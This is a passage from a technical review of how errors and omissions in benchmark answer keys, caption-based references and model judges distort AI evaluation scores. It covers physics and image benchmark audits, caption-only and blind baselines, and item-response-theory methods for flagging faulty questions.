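Giving the judge the image should remedy omissions and distortions, but only if the judge can read the image well. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* by planting errors in good answers. They took 600 questions or requests about images from existing benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a good answer to each, then wrote versions of the answers with errors, such as changing a dalmatian to a labrador or adding a statue to a park. People checked that each error was subtle but serious enough to deserve a lower score.

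Four leading models from early 2026 acted as judges, always with the image. These are the shares of planted errors they missed:

| How the judge marked the answer | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 32.3% | 44.1% | 41.6% | 40.6% |
| Separate scores for several aspects | 27.8% | 28.2% | 24.6% | 33.3% |
| Choice between the good and altered answers | 13.1% | 15.7% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
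| One score, with the good answer as a reference | 15.1% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 21.8% |

A judge with the image but no reference missed about a third or more of the errors when it gave one overall score. Scoring several aspects separately helped, but a general rubric alone mostly made things worse. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but didn't lower the score.

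The reference seems to help a lot, but the rows don't measure quite the same thing. Without a reference, a judge was counted as missing an error if it gave both versions the same score, but with one, only if it gave the altered answer full marks. A judge that gave both versions 4 out of 5 would therefore miss the error under the first rule but could catch it under the second. The references were also unusually helpful, because each differed from the altered answer only in the planted error. When *Seeing Isn’t Believing* used a newly generated, reworded reference, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. Real references differ from a model's answer in many more ways, so miss rates with them are probably higher.

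The judges also marked down answers that deserved full credit. Human reviewers decided that some of the alterations, such as paraphrases, were harmless and shouldn't affect the score. Even with the image and a good reference, the judges gave full marks to only 17% to 26% of these answers. The sample isn't typical, because each answer came from a failed attempt to plant an error, so many may be borderline cases. Still, the judges often penalised acceptable answers for differing from the reference.

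## Can a lossy reference make models look better than they are?

A benchmark can mark every answer correctly and still make a model look better than it is. Questions written from a caption or summary can cover only what it mentions. Suppose there are 100 possible questions about a photograph, and 20 of them are about things in its caption. A model can answer 19 of those 20 but only 40 of the other 80. It would score 95% on a test written from the caption but 59% on all 100 questions. Checking the answer key against the photograph wouldn't reveal the problem, because every reference answer is right.

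These numbers are invented, but real captions probably bias scores in the same direction, because they describe the main parts of a scene, which are usually the easiest to recognise. Scoring against captions can also hide differences between models. If no caption mentions the small print on a label, a model that can read it scores no better than one that can't.

Researchers can check for this problem with a caption-only baseline, in which a model answers the questions from a caption instead of the image or video. If this model scores nearly as well as one given the full input, answering the questions may require little information that the caption leaves out.

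### Captions in place of videos

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu et al., 2026) used this baseline in an October audit of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, taking about 300 questions from most of them. For the full-video score, Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions, usually from 32 frames of each video. For the caption test, a small model, AuroraCap-7B, described each of 32 frames in one short sentence, without seeing the other frames or the question. Claude Opus 5 then read the sentences in order and answered.

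The caption reader came within 5 points of the full-video score on 23 of the 78 benchmarks with complete results, and beat it on 9. Gemini with a single frame came within 5 points on only 8. A score on 300 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points, so some of the close results and narrow wins could be due to chance.

The results also varied with the ability a benchmark is meant to test. Captions or a single frame were the first shortcut to come within 5 points on 17 of 45 perception benchmarks, but on only 2 of 20 spatial and physical benchmarks and 1 of 18 temporal ones. Separate descriptions of frames probably preserve what is in view better than they preserve layout or movement. However, 6 of the temporal benchmarks had already failed an easier test that showed the attacker only the answer options.

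The audit shows that questions in many video benchmarks require little information that short captions leave out. Because it doesn't trace how the builders wrote those questions, it can't show that they worked from captions.

Claude Opus 5 read the captions while Gemini 3.5 Flash processed the video, so Claude may have won some comparisons because it reasons better, despite having less information. Song and colleagues partly checked this by using Claude Opus 5 with 32 frames to set the full-video score. The number of benchmarks on which captions or a single frame were the first successful shortcut fell from 27 to 22. The choice of model explains some of the result, but probably not most of it. These counts include single-frame successes, so they don't isolate the effect of captions.

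*Seeing Is Not Reasoning* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by giving each model the image in one run and a caption in another. It tested 8 open models on 9 image benchmarks. In roughly a third of the 72 combinations, the model did at least as well with the caption as with the image. But InternVL3-14B wrote all the captions, and it is larger than four of the models tested, so those four may have gained from descriptions by a model that reads images better than they do.

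Captions can also score higher than direct video input because a model given the video sees too little of it. In *CapMem* (2026), captions covering the whole video beat direct video input for 8 of 12 models, but the gains came mainly on videos longer than 20 minutes, where limits on frames and input length matter most. On shorter videos, captions generally did worse. *OACap* warns against treating scores from direct video as strict upper bounds on scores from captions. Missing frames are a less likely explanation for most of Song and colleagues' results, because the captions, like the video input, covered only 32 frames.

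### How much does a caption lose?

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes questions written from images and measures how many a reader can still answer from a caption. It has 33,027 multiple-choice questions on 657 images, about 50 per image. Language models drafted the questions from a list of 69 kinds of useful information, such as colour, table layout or what someone could do with an object. The researchers removed questions that a text-only model could often answer without the image.

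Each model under test first answered the questions from the images. It then wrote a caption for each image without knowing the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered from that caption. These are the drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models:

| Model | Everyday photographs | Documents | Product pages | Robotics and first-person scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
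| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 | 16.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 |

LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored only about 9 points below GPT-5 when both had the images, so it could answer many questions about details that its captions omitted or described badly. Some of the loss may also come from Qwen2.5-72B misreading the captions.

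The paper's summary says that models "nearly identical" on image questions can differ by up to 32% in how useful their captions are. This is misleading, because the 32.3-point gap is between GPT-5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which aren't nearly identical on images. A better example is Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which were 1.1 points apart on images but 17.2 points apart on captions.

The 32.3-point gap between GPT-5's and LLaVA-OneVision-7B's captions is also easy to confuse with the 32.4 points that LLaVA-OneVision-7B lost through captioning. The figures are close by coincidence. GPT-5 started about 9 points ahead and lost about 9 points through captioning, so its initial lead and its loss nearly cancel when the gap is calculated (9 + 32.4 − 9.2).

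Most of these captions were long, averaging 317 words. The very short captions that Yang and colleagues asked for averaged 21 words and left out much more. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% with short captions and 90.1% with very long ones, on a scale that gives partial credit when the reader replies that the caption doesn't contain the answer. Questions written from one-line captions like COCO's would probably miss a large share of what CaptionQA asks about.

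### Guessing without the input

A caption reader can also score well by guessing from the wording of the questions. Song and colleagues tested for this separately and found that, on 17 benchmarks, an attacker with only the answer options came within 5 points of the full-video score. On another 13, the attacker also needed the question text to get that close.

On ExAct, a benchmark about assessing physical skills, Claude Opus 5 picked the correct answer to 240 of 300 questions when given only the answer options. In one item, four of the five options refer to a "player" and the correct one refers to a "participant". The reference answer may be accurate, and writing it from a more detailed source wouldn't remove this clue.

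To separate guessing from the effect of captions, researchers also need a blind baseline, in which the model gets the question and options but no caption or image. Fu and colleagues found that captions worked slightly better than images on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions. But the models averaged 42.7% without an image and only 46.5% with one, so the captions' success there is weak evidence of what they contain. Captions also worked about as well as images on CountBench, which asks how many objects are in a picture. There, accuracy was only 9.5% without an image and 78.6% with one, so the captions must have supplied most of the information.

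*SAW-Bench* (2026) and *Cambrian-S* (2025) use both baselines for video. *Cambrian-S* found that captions beat chance by more than 20% on several well-known benchmarks. It also subtracts the blind score to measure what the captions add.

Even if a caption reader beats the blind baseline, the caption may not contain the answer. One question in Song and colleagues' audit asks why a blade stopped moving. The captions mention a man, a garden and a drone, and later something small lying on a white platform. Three of the five options involve a baby, a lady or a girl, none of whom the captions mention. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose "the man stopped it", but it could have reached that answer largely by elimination.

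A high caption-only score also doesn't show how a model given the full video found its answers, since that model may have examined the video carefully. If the answer key came from captions, a model that sees only the captions may score well partly because they help it predict the key, including the key's mistakes.

A low caption-only score is also hard to interpret, because the caption may be bad. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a CLEVR picture contains a small yellow cube that is partly hidden. According to the caption, the object "appears cylindrical or rounded", so the model answers "a cylinder" from the caption but gets the shape right from the image. A better caption could have preserved the answer. Trying several captioning models would help show whether the questions need the image.

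### Credit for the label maker's mistakes

A model can also get credit for a wrong answer if the answer key contains the same mistake, whereas with guessing and narrow questions the credited answer is correct. Suppose a model mistook kites for birds when it captioned a photograph, and the answer key repeats the error. A newer version of that model may make the same mistake when it sees the photograph, and the benchmark would mark it correct.

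Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, tested the simplest case, in which a model is scored against its own labels. They kept human-written questions on maths and language understanding but replaced the human answers with a model's. They then divided that model's accuracy by the average accuracy of seven models, so a ratio of 1 means average. Using the model's own labels raised its ratio by 0.092 on maths and 0.055 on language understanding. The model earned marks for repeating its own mistakes, while other models lost marks for correct answers that contradicted its labels.

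When the models also wrote the questions, the total advantage rose only slightly, to 0.103 and 0.058. Shared label errors therefore seem to matter more than a model's familiarity with its own topics or style. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) notes that a model can also favour itself when it acts as judge, and that the biases may compound when one model both writes and scores the test.

Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key can also benefit related models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they were 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same answer if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more likely if they shared an architecture, after adjusting for other characteristics such as accuracy.

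None of these experiments used captions or summaries, so applying their results to lossy references is an inference. That inference is more convincing for distortions than for omissions. A related model could easily mistake the same kites for birds, but a model that can see a notebook has no particular reason to miss it just because the caption leaves it out.

Using a label maker from another model family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate at which both accept one is

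p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers tested 15 open models with simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to determine whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families (8.9%, against 9.8% for the same family). With another type of classifier, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%, against 8.4%).

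The formula helps explain why. Suppose both models accept 10% of false claims. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 2.0%. A more accurate label maker can therefore be a better safeguard than an unrelated one, although Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also tend to share more mistakes.

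Shared errors could also affect benchmarks built to avoid other shortcuts. In CaptionQA, people reviewed a question only if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't both choose its reference answer. If both models made the same mistake as the question writer, nobody would have caught it, and both would get credit for the wrong answer when tested. The effect is probably small, because Yang and colleagues checked 50 finished questions in each of the four domains and found that 95% to 100% were accurate.

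Song and colleagues also built a test of 840 difficult questions from the benchmarks they audited. Claude Opus 5 checked the reference answers against the video frames, then took the test. If it had approved any wrong answers, it could have raised its score by repeating them, but nobody has measured this effect. With tools for inspecting the videos, Claude Opus 5 scored 70.6%, behind GPT-6 Astra at 79.3%, so any advantage wasn't enough to put it first.

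## How much of the best models' remaining error belongs to the answer key?

In audits of leading models' failures on physics problems, photographs and simple reasoning questions, the share caused by benchmark errors has ranged from almost none to nearly all. The audits count benchmark errors of every kind, including arithmetic slips, vague questions and faulty scoring programs. They therefore don't measure how much information a caption or summary loses, but they do show what happens when models score close to the maximum.

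### Physics questions from public sources

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six physics benchmarks, using only text questions with a definite final answer. They used 100 questions from each of the three benchmarks that draw on existing exercises and exams.

To save time, physics PhD students reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model had up to five attempts at each PHYBench question and one at each of the others. The students classified each failure as a benchmark error (a flawed question or reference), a grader error (a correct answer that the scoring program rejected) or a model error. The scores below come from separate runs and are averages over four attempts.

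| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6-Sol's score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |

The benchmark or the grader was at fault in 148 of the 152 cases, or 97%. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), which equals the reference answer of √6P/18, but the scoring program gave it no marks. A PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's flight time but gives no distance or timing. The data may have been lost when someone adapted the question from a longer exercise, but the paper doesn't trace the cause.

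The researchers then removed the flawed questions and scored all three models again, with a language model as judge. Scores rose by an average of 46 points across the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

The paper's counts allow an estimate of how much dropping questions and better grading each raise the score, though the paper doesn't separate the two effects. In the run that the experts reviewed, the PRISM-Physics grader accepted 26 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 100 answers. Dropping the 26 flawed questions leaves 26 accepted answers out of 74, or 35%. Accepting the 48 correct answers that the grader rejected then raises the score to 100%. In that order, dropping questions adds 9 points and better grading adds 65, but if the grading is corrected first, it adds 48 points and dropping questions adds 26.

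The same calculation for all three benchmarks gives an average rise of 49 points, with 30 to 38 from better grading and 11 to 19 from dropping questions. Better grading therefore accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of the rise. UGPhysics, whose evaluation already included a language-model judge, is the exception, since most of its rise comes from dropping questions.

Two people reviewed 112 of the 152 failures and disagreed on the labels for 32, which a third reviewer settled. Most of these disagreements were over whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault. In only nine did one reviewer blame the model. Even if all nine were model errors, the benchmark or the grader would still be at fault in at least 139 of the 152 failures (91%). However, all the reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which could have led both reviewers of a case to the same mistake.

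The audit reviewed only answers that the original graders had rejected, so it could find correct answers that had been marked wrong. Some of the accepted answers may be wrong but match a wrong reference, and the audit would have missed these.

### Physics questions written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions written by specialists. GPT-5.6-Sol had up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions and failed 98 of them on every attempt. The reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. One question asks for a ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so the reference answer, −√2, is impossible. It came from an arithmetic mistake at the last step, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, was correct.

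Removing the 86 flawed questions raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%. The benchmark already used a language-model judge, so nearly all of this rise comes from dropping questions. Dropping 86 questions that a model keeps failing would raise its score even if every question were sound, so this result depends more on the reviewers' decisions than the PHYBench and PRISM-Physics results do. Two reviewers disagreed on 24 of these cases, and in 13 of them one blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model. If all 13 were model errors, the benchmark and grader would still account for 77 of the 98 failures.

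Repeated attempts also make the key's share look larger. A model that makes occasional mistakes will usually get a question right within five attempts, but if the reference is wrong, a correct answer is marked wrong every time. The scores allow a rough estimate of the key's share for single attempts. GPT-5.6-Sol originally lost the equivalent of about 107 questions out of 202, and about 25 of the 116 that remained after the audit. The removed questions therefore account for about three quarters of its original errors, compared with 88% of the persistent failures.

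CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, is a better test because the experts reviewed every question, whether or not the model had failed it. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader, so better grading and the removal of hard questions can't explain much of the rise. A repair could still make a question easier by stating an assumption that the model would otherwise have had to work out. Each question also had only one reviewer.

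On CritPt, the sixth benchmark, the cause of the rise is less clear. Artificial Analysis reported a score of 32.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol on all 70 challenges. Ansari and colleagues didn't have the official reference answers, so experts worked out their own for 56 of the challenges. Against these, the model scored 82.6% before anyone had repaired a question. Even if it failed the other 14, it would score 66% overall, about twice the published figure. The original references or grader must therefore differ a lot from the experts', but nobody outside the benchmark can tell which is responsible without the official answers.

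Some errors are clearly the model's own. One question asks for the sum of three symmetry factors in a set of diagrams. GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 on all four attempts, but then added their reciprocals instead of the factors.

### Images that models couldn't classify

Benchmarks built from items that earlier models got wrong tend to collect mislabeled items along with difficult ones. ImageNet-Hard, for example, consists of 10,980 images that the model CLIP failed to classify from any of 324 zoomed and cropped views.

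*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how often wrong labels occur among the images that classifiers fail on. It used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, which people had recently relabelled by drawing a box around each noticeable object. Judged by the new labels, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% for the images on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong. A mislabelled image was about 13 times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be marked wrong for all 66, because a model that recognises the object still doesn't match the label.

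In November 2026, Guo scored 103 classifiers on ImageNet-Hard. For the five most accurate, 42% to 48% of errors were on images flagged as mislabelled. About half the benchmark's images come from ImageNet, and for most of those the flags come from the human relabelling. For the sketches and photographs from other sources, an image was flagged only if both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judged its label wrong.

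On the ImageNet images, using only human labels, the range is 47% to 51%. The two AI judges probably missed many wrong labels on the other images. A volunteer labelled 200 of those without seeing the judges' answers, could decide on 143, and found wrong labels on 41%. The judges caught about two thirds of these wrong labels, and the volunteer agreed with 84% of the judges' flags.

These percentages don't mean that wrong labels caused nearly half of the errors. About a third of the images are flagged, so even errors unrelated to the labels would fall on flagged images about a third of the time. A model can also misidentify the object in a mislabelled image, and its answer would then be wrong even if the label were corrected.

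Guo tested this on ImageNet by counting an answer as correct only if it named an object that people had found in the picture, leaving out pictures that contain none of ImageNet's classes. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, which is within the margin of error. About 26% of its apparent errors were correct and 13% of its apparent successes were wrong, but it had more successes than errors, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

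The best model received false credit surprisingly often, matching the original label on about 40% of the mislabelled ImageNet images. It may have learned the same labelling habits from its training data, or the people who relabelled the images may have missed some objects. For 14% of ImageNet's images, an earlier human relabelling disagrees with this one about whether the original label is right.

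Choosing images that models get wrong doesn't always produce a bad answer key. ImageNet-A also began with images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. The volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of the images they could decide on, about the same rate as in ImageNet itself.

Some hard images are also correctly labelled. Guo took ImageNet pictures that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had misclassified, and kept the 444 on which both human relabellings confirmed the label and found nothing else in the picture. Models not used in the selection averaged only 44% on these.

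### Simple questions that models still got wrong

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that when models reach about 95% on a benchmark, the remaining errors are mostly faults in the key. They gave samples of questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong references, removed ambiguous or contradictory questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks.

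They then compared the average number of errors per model before and after the cleaning. The share that disappeared varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Share of errors caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|
| SingleOp, SingleEq and MultiArith (simple arithmetic problems) | 89–93% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 10% |
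| MMLU (high-school maths questions) | 5% |
| Logical deduction and navigation puzzles | 0% |

The puzzles had no faults because a program generated them together with their answers, much as in CLEVR. On GSM8K, about half of the errors were real mistakes by the models. They averaged 10.1 errors on the original sample of 300 questions and 5.2 on the 274 that remained after faulty questions were removed.

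The researchers checked each remaining error by hand, and some are hard to excuse. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models said "it" meant the pen instead of the coffee. Some mistakes followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses would carry 4,422 students, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there were a remainder. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems with a prime number as the answer.

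The cleaning probably missed some faults, because nobody inspected questions where every model agreed with the reference. But those questions add nothing to the models' error counts, so the remaining errors are still good evidence of real failures.

Those results are for models available in January 2025. Newer models do much better on elementary arithmetic. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports that the leading models of 2026 have saturated GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school maths problems derived from GSM8K.

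The best models still fail other simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains groups of closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. They then removed 115 of the remaining 251 because of ambiguous questions, wrong references, grading problems or variants that changed the task.

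The top five models of November 2026 answered 96% to 98% of the final 544 questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 then checked the wrong answers from all 18 models tested and flagged only 3% as possibly correct. This is weaker evidence than a human review, since Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested. But about three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading an image, such as miscounting objects, which fits real weaknesses in the models.

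Here, repeated failure on the same question is also weaker evidence that the key is wrong than it was in the physics audit. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single attempts and only 97.9% when one correct answer in four attempts was enough, so it failed nearly the same questions each time. A wrong reference would produce that pattern, but so would a picture detail that the model consistently misreads. Kelly and colleagues wrote the questions to make models fail, so these error rates don't apply to simple questions in general.

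### Do errors in the key change which model looks best?

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) and found that ordinary label errors could change the ranking of models. In the recent audits, correcting the errors changed the comparison between models a lot on one benchmark and very little on another.

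Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points on PHYBench (46.5% against 26.5%), but after the re-grading the two were almost level, at 89.9% and 90.2%. The scoring program had probably handled Gemini's way of writing formulas better than GPT's. On the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard, about a third of the labels were wrong, but accepting only the objects people had found moved none of the top ten models by more than two places.

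The physics comparison may slightly favour GPT-5.6-Sol, because the reviewers looked only at questions that it had failed. A faulty question that GPT-5.6-Sol passed stayed in the test, even if other models lost marks on it. On CMT-Benchmark, which doesn't have this problem, the open model Kimi K3 was half a point ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol before the repairs and 3 points behind afterwards, but with only about 50 questions this could easily be chance.

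### When does the key's error rate matter most?

Errors in the answer key matter most when the model makes few errors of its own. Suppose 5% of the references on a 2,000-question test are wrong. Suppose also, as in the simplest version of the ceiling formula, that the wrong references are spread at random and the model's wrong answers never match them.

| | Model with 70% true accuracy | Model with 95% true accuracy |
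|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 600 | 100 |
| Correct answers marked wrong | 70 | 95 |
| Apparent errors | 670 | 195 |
| Share of apparent errors due to the key | 10% | 49% |

Ignoring the faulty references barely changes the conclusions about the weaker model's mistakes, but about half of the stronger model's apparent mistakes are correct answers. Faulty references also make progress harder to see. If the stronger model improves from 95% to 97%, its real errors fall by 40%, from 100 to 60, but its apparent errors fall by only 19%, from 195 to 157. Even the revised MedCalc-Bench, with an estimated upper bound of 95% to 97%, could hide much of the difference between two very accurate models.

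This problem can affect low scores too, because the calculation depends on the model's true accuracy. GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47% on the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. If the reviewers were right about the 86 flawed questions, a model that answered every sound question correctly and never matched a flawed reference would have scored 57%, only 10 points higher.

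## How can wrong or incomplete references be found?

To find out whether a reference is right, someone has to go back to the raw input. Doing this for every item usually takes too much expert time, so auditors often work on a sample. A sound audit has five steps:

| Step | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record how the builders made each reference | Faults that affect every reference from the same source or program | One-off mistakes |
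| 2. Answer a random sample of items again from the raw input, without seeing the old answers | Details that the thinner version dropped or changed | Anything the new annotator also overlooks or misreads |
| 3. Compare the new answers with the old ones | Items on which the two conflict | Mistakes that both answers share |
| 4. Send the conflicts to experts who have the raw input | Which answer is wrong, or whether both are acceptable | Nothing conclusive if the experts disagree |
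| 5. Give the experts a random sample of the agreements too | Mistakes that both answers share | Rare mistakes, if the sample is small |

The last step, checking some of the answers that agree with the key, is easy to skip but can change the result. Suppose an auditor answers 200 randomly chosen questions again, and 30 of the new answers conflict with the key. Experts decide that the key is wrong on 18 of those, which suggests an error rate of 9%. They then check 50 of the 170 agreements and find that both answers are wrong on 2 of them, or 4%. At that rate, the 170 agreements contain about 7 more errors, and the estimated error rate rises to 12%.

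### Tracing references to their source

Some labels rest on weak evidence, and an auditor who knows where the labels came from can check those first. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment AI, includes 900 labels for whether a person suits a job, all taken from records of what people did. Of the 422 negative labels, 207 mean only that someone looked at a job without applying, which a well-qualified person might do because the office is too far away.

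A record of sources also helps auditors trace an error through several benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes a question about how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. When the builders of the MMLU-Pro benchmark turned the problem into a ten-option question, the key became 198.7 metres, although the correct answer was also among the options. A second benchmark, JudgeBench, copied the wrong key.

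The people who answer the questions again shouldn't see this record, though. *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a paper on explaining emotions in conversations, recorded where each label came from. The three annotators who relabelled a sample weren't shown this source, the label itself or a language model's suggestion.

### Why auditors should answer first

An auditor who sees the photograph of the cat together with the reference answer, "a lamp", will probably approve the answer because the lamp is there. If the auditor sees only the photograph and the question "What is next to the cat?", they might answer "a notebook", and the conflict reveals that the reference is incomplete.

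*InstanceBench* (2026) tests whether models can find the object that a phrase describes. To check its reference answers, two annotators who had not seen the images before chose the object for each of 300 phrases, without knowing the benchmark's answer. A third person settled any disagreement between the annotators or with the benchmark's answer.

Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceAV-Bench*, checked both the lists of events used to write their questions and the finished questions. Their benchmark has 2,200 multiple-choice questions about 578 long videos. Models first listed the events in each video minute by minute. One of the authors then replayed each video and checked its list for missing events, misheard speech and people the models had confused with each other. The author corrected small faults and sent unreliable lists back for the models to redo, and GPT-5.1 then wrote questions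 from the checked lists. An event restored before the questions are written can still become part of one, whereas a later audit can only repair or remove existing questions.

Several rounds of filtering then removed about half of the candidate questions. Six graduate students audited 330 of the remaining 2,200, with three reviewing each question. They watched the video segments each question relied on and formed a judgement before looking at the event list, the question or its supporting notes. A senior annotator settled disagreements.

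The audit found errors in 13 questions (3.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.3% to 6.4%), of which 4 (1.2% of all questions) were rejected and 9 were corrected. The rejection rate therefore understates how many questions were faulty, but not all of these errors would affect a score. Three questions had an answer that was unsupported, incomplete or not the only correct one, and four had wording that allowed a different answer. Other faults included wrong timestamps and implausible wrong options.

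The three reviewers agreed closely (kappa 0.82), but they mostly watched only the segments that a question cited, about four minutes of videos that average 35 minutes. They could have missed something elsewhere in the video that made a second answer correct. The study also had no comparison group that saw the key first, so it doesn't measure how much showing the key later helped.

Checking references against video is slow. The 578 videos last 339.5 hours, so one person would need more than eight working weeks to play each one once. If each segment cited for the 330 questions lasts a minute, the three reviewers spent about 60 hours watching. They earned $15 an hour, so the watching cost roughly $900, not counting the time they needed to make decisions.

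For *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark of first-person videos, three outside experts each reviewed 756 steps of recorded activities. This audit and two other human studies together took about 300 person-hours. The experts saw the existing annotations alongside the video, which may have made them more likely to approve annotations that were plausible but incomplete.

Auditors can look at the key once they have committed to an answer, since their own answer may be wrong. In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) split the review of their Korean exam-style questions into two stages. Reviewers first judged each question by itself, then saw the list of facts and rules that a model had used to write it and checked whether the question required anything else.

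Planted errors can show whether the auditors are reliable. In *NextMe-800*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) had four annotators check the captions of 613 segments of first-person video, with some deliberately wrong captions mixed in. They excluded one annotator who performed poorly. The others raised no objection to 88% of the real captions, and most of the errors they found were minor, such as confusing the left and right hands.

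### Using models' answers to decide where to look

Models' past answers can help auditors find suspect references without running the models again. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) used the saved answers of three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every readable answer was the same option, which differed from the reference.

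The key may still be right on some of the 134 questions. When two of the models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. The researchers therefore call the 134 questions candidates for human review. An early version of their program replaced some answers with the reference answer, which cut the number of candidates to 12. An audit program should leave unreadable answers blank instead.

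With more models, auditors can look at which ones fail a question. Models that do well on the whole test should also do better than others on each question. If weaker models tend to get a question right and stronger ones get it wrong, the reference may be faulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used three measures of this kind on nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions flagged by these measures. Their program screened about 1,000 questions in a minute.

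No single measure found all 88 questions that Vendrow and colleagues had judged faulty in a sample of 997 from GSM8K.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from exam research, describes how the chance of getting a question right depends on the test taker's ability. In a simple version, each test taker has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer is

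P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance rises with ability. If a = 2 and b = 1, a test taker with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance. This rises to 50% for an ability of 1 and 88% for an ability of 2. Nobody knows these numbers in advance. A computer estimates them from a table of who got which questions right, choosing the values that make the observed results most likely.

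A fuller version adds a floor c and a ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The floor is a very weak test taker's chance of getting the mark, such as 25% for someone guessing among four options. The ceiling is a very strong test taker's chance, which should be close to 100% if the question and reference are sound. If the reference is wrong, strong models lose the mark for finding the right answer, so the chance of getting the mark falls as ability rises.

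Land and Bikel's May 2026 method looks for this reversal. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They first estimated the models' abilities, using questions on which the better models did better. Then they fitted two curves to each question, one with a ceiling of 1, which could only rise with ability, and one with a ceiling of 0, which could only fall. The method flags a question if the falling curve fits better.

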